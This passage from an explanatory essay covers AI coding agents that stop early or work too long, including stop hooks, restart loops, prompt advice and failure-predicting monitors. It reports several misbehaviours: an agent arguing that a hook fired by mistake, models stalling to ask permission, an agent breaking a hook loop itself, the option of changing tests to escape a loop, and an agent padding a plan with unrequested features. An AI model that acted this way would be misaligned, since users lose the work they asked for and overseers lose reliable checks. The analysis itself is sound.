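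But an invalid script should have failed with the earlier models too, and Claude's replies described the hook's instructions. An Anthropic engineer asked LatencyKills to send in a session to investigate, but the thread does not contain a result, so it isn't clear whether the model or the script was at fault.

A hook can keep a turn from ending, but it can't control what the model does with the extra turn. LatencyKills's agent used part of it to argue that the hook had fired by mistake. A sturdier hook would run the tests itself and keep the agent from stopping until they passed.

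A simpler method is to let the agent stop and then start it again. Programmers call this the "Ralph Wiggum" method, after the dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. A basic version needs only a few lines:

```bash
for run in $(seq 1 20); do
    ./all_features_work.sh && break
    agent "Build the next unfinished feature in features.json"
done
```

The script checks whether every feature works. If not, it starts an agent on the next feature, up to 20 times. Each run begins with an empty context window, so the loop also acts as a context reset. An early stop does little harm because another run follows, and the script, not the agent, determines whether the project is finished.

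Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working system of this kind in an evening with a script and a JSON file. In his view, most of the effort in commercial versions goes into making them secure, easy to monitor and able to recover from crashes. These loops appear to be popular, but the evidence for them consists of developers' reports.

### Instructions to keep going

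The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, recommended telling the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". It also recommended telling the model to look things up with tools instead of guessing and, optionally, to plan each step. The three instructions together raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by "close to 20%".

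This is the only remedy for which these companies give a figure, but the figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say whether the gain was 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems with the reminders, so its score without them could have been about 35% or about 46%. In a separate comparison, asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, which suggests that the other two reminders accounted for most of the gain. OpenAI did not separately test the instruction to keep going.

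The instruction addressed a complaint much like those of 2023. In *Fast, Cheap, or Smart*, kangax found that GPT-4.1 often explained what to do instead of doing it, or asked for permission first. The recommended prompt states when the model may end its turn and doesn't use emotional appeals for more effort, which had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores in Aider.

OpenAI has adjusted this advice with almost every new model. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* offered a stronger version, which told the model never to hand work back because it was uncertain, but to make a reasonable assumption, carry on and write the assumption down. This could have helped GPT-5 in *NL2Repo-Bench*, where it often stopped to ask whether to proceed. But the guide also included prompts for making GPT-5 do less, because by default it gathered a lot of information before acting.

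OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advised developers to use fewer absolute rules and describe the desired result instead. It also recommended telling the model what must be true before it gives a final answer, and when to try again, ask or stop.

Early stopping returned with GPT-6 Astra, this time because the model stops to ask questions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI suggests a prompt telling Astra not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens", but gives no figures for how often Astra stops to ask or how much the prompt helps.

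### When stopping is the right choice

All these remedies assume that the agent should continue, but some jobs are not worth finishing. If p is the chance that further work will succeed, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the remaining work, continuing is worthwhile when:

p × V > c

Suppose a bug fix is worth $10 to the user and finishing the attempt would cost another $2. The agent should continue if it has more than a 20% chance of success. The money already spent makes no difference, because stopping won't bring it back.

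At a 15% chance, the agent should apparently give up, since it would spend $2 for an expected return of $1.50. But perhaps the first 20 cents of that work would reveal whether the fix is possible. The user would then pay the other $1.80 only in the 15% of cases where it is:

0.15 × ($10 − $1.80) − $0.20 = $1.03

The expected gain is now positive, so the agent should run the quick test before deciding. An agent that gives up at the first sign of trouble may miss many chances like this.

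The calculation is different when part of a job is useful on its own. If each of Sol's 81 documents had some value to the user, the agent only had to decide whether the next one was worth doing. Page 12 was probably worth about as much as page 11. On a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra work and the user benefits, so they may disagree about when the agent should stop.

### Ending runs that will fail

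Estimating the chance of success is the hard part in practice. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to do this for coding agents. After step 5, and after every third step from then on, their monitor reads the agent's last three actions and the results, estimates the risk that the run will fail, and ends the run if the risk is above a set level.

The researchers replayed 1,276 completed runs to work out what the monitor would have saved. They compared the cost per solved task with and without it:

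new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − r)

Here g is the share of the agents' costs that early stopping saves, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor ends by mistake. Stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if g is greater than m + r.

Large models often failed this test because they were expensive to run. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it saved 16.0% of the agent's costs and ended 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. But the monitoring cost 44.9% of what the agent would have cost without it, so each solved task became about 35% more expensive. In another case, monitoring by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20 for runs that would have cost $28.44 without it.

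The small monitor did better. The table gives the results for the researchers' main version, which they also tested on part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more:

| Runs | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
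| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

The third row looks much worse when measured by number of runs, because the monitor stopped 30 runs that would have failed and 40 that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task still fell because it reflects only what a lost solution cost to produce, not what it was worth to the user.

Even the cautious result in the first row is of doubtful value. The monitor stopped six runs that would have failed and three that would have succeeded. This saved about $1.55 across 425 runs, or roughly 50 cents for each solution lost. Anyone who values a working bug fix at more than that would have done better to let every run finish. Early stopping would make more sense if the savings paid for a fresh attempt at the same task, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

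The monitor's predictions were also fairly weak. In comparisons between moments from a failed and a successful Luna run at a similar cost, it rated the failed run as riskier about 62% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers had set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs, but on Pro it stopped 27.8% of Luna's successful runs.

Repeated checks may account for some of this increase. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed from the Start* that a successful run has to pass every check. If two checks each wrongly stop 2% of successful runs, together they can stop up to 4%. But Luna's typical successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, so it faced only one more check on Pro. Most of the increase probably came from the monitor giving higher risk scores to successful runs on the unfamiliar tasks.

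Ruan and colleagues instead used the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. From these, a simple classifier could often predict failure within the first round or two, when predictions based on the agent's visible behaviour were hardly better than guessing. When set to keep 90% of successful runs, the classifier saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the tokens, depending on the model and the task. In the best case, ignoring the overhead of monitoring, tokens per success would fall by about 56%.

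These savings are much larger than most of those in *StopLoss*, but they come from small models playing a text-based crafting game and shopping in a simulated store, so they may not carry over to programming. Users of commercial models also can't see the internal numbers, so only the provider could run such a monitor.

### The costs of too much persistence

Agents can also work too long. Cursor had been telling models in its prompt to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. This worked well with older models, but GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks it searched repeatedly when it could have answered from memory. Cursor got better results after toning down the prompt. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may also run far more tests than a small change needs.

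A loop that waits for every test to pass would run forever if the tests contradicted each other, like those in *Truthgate*, unless the agent changed a test. One commenter in the stop hook thread had seen turns in which four hooks kept sending Claude back until Claude broke the loop itself. A limit on the number of runs, such as the 20 in the script above, keeps the loop from running forever. The agent also needs a way to report that the task is impossible.

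Persistence can also lead an agent to do things the user did not ask for. Anthropic's planning agent turned a one-sentence request for a game maker into a plan with music, sharing links and an AI-assisted level designer. The engineer had told it to be ambitious, but another user might resent paying for the extras. An agent that never asks questions may spend hours building the wrong thing because of one bad assumption.

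The risk is greater when the agent can't undo its actions. For GPT-5, OpenAI advised letting an agent search freely but making it much quicker to ask before deleting a file or making a payment. Its guide for GPT-6 recommends finishing all the preparation first, so that the user's approval is the last step. An agent about to publish a website, for example, would build and test the whole site, then stop and ask.
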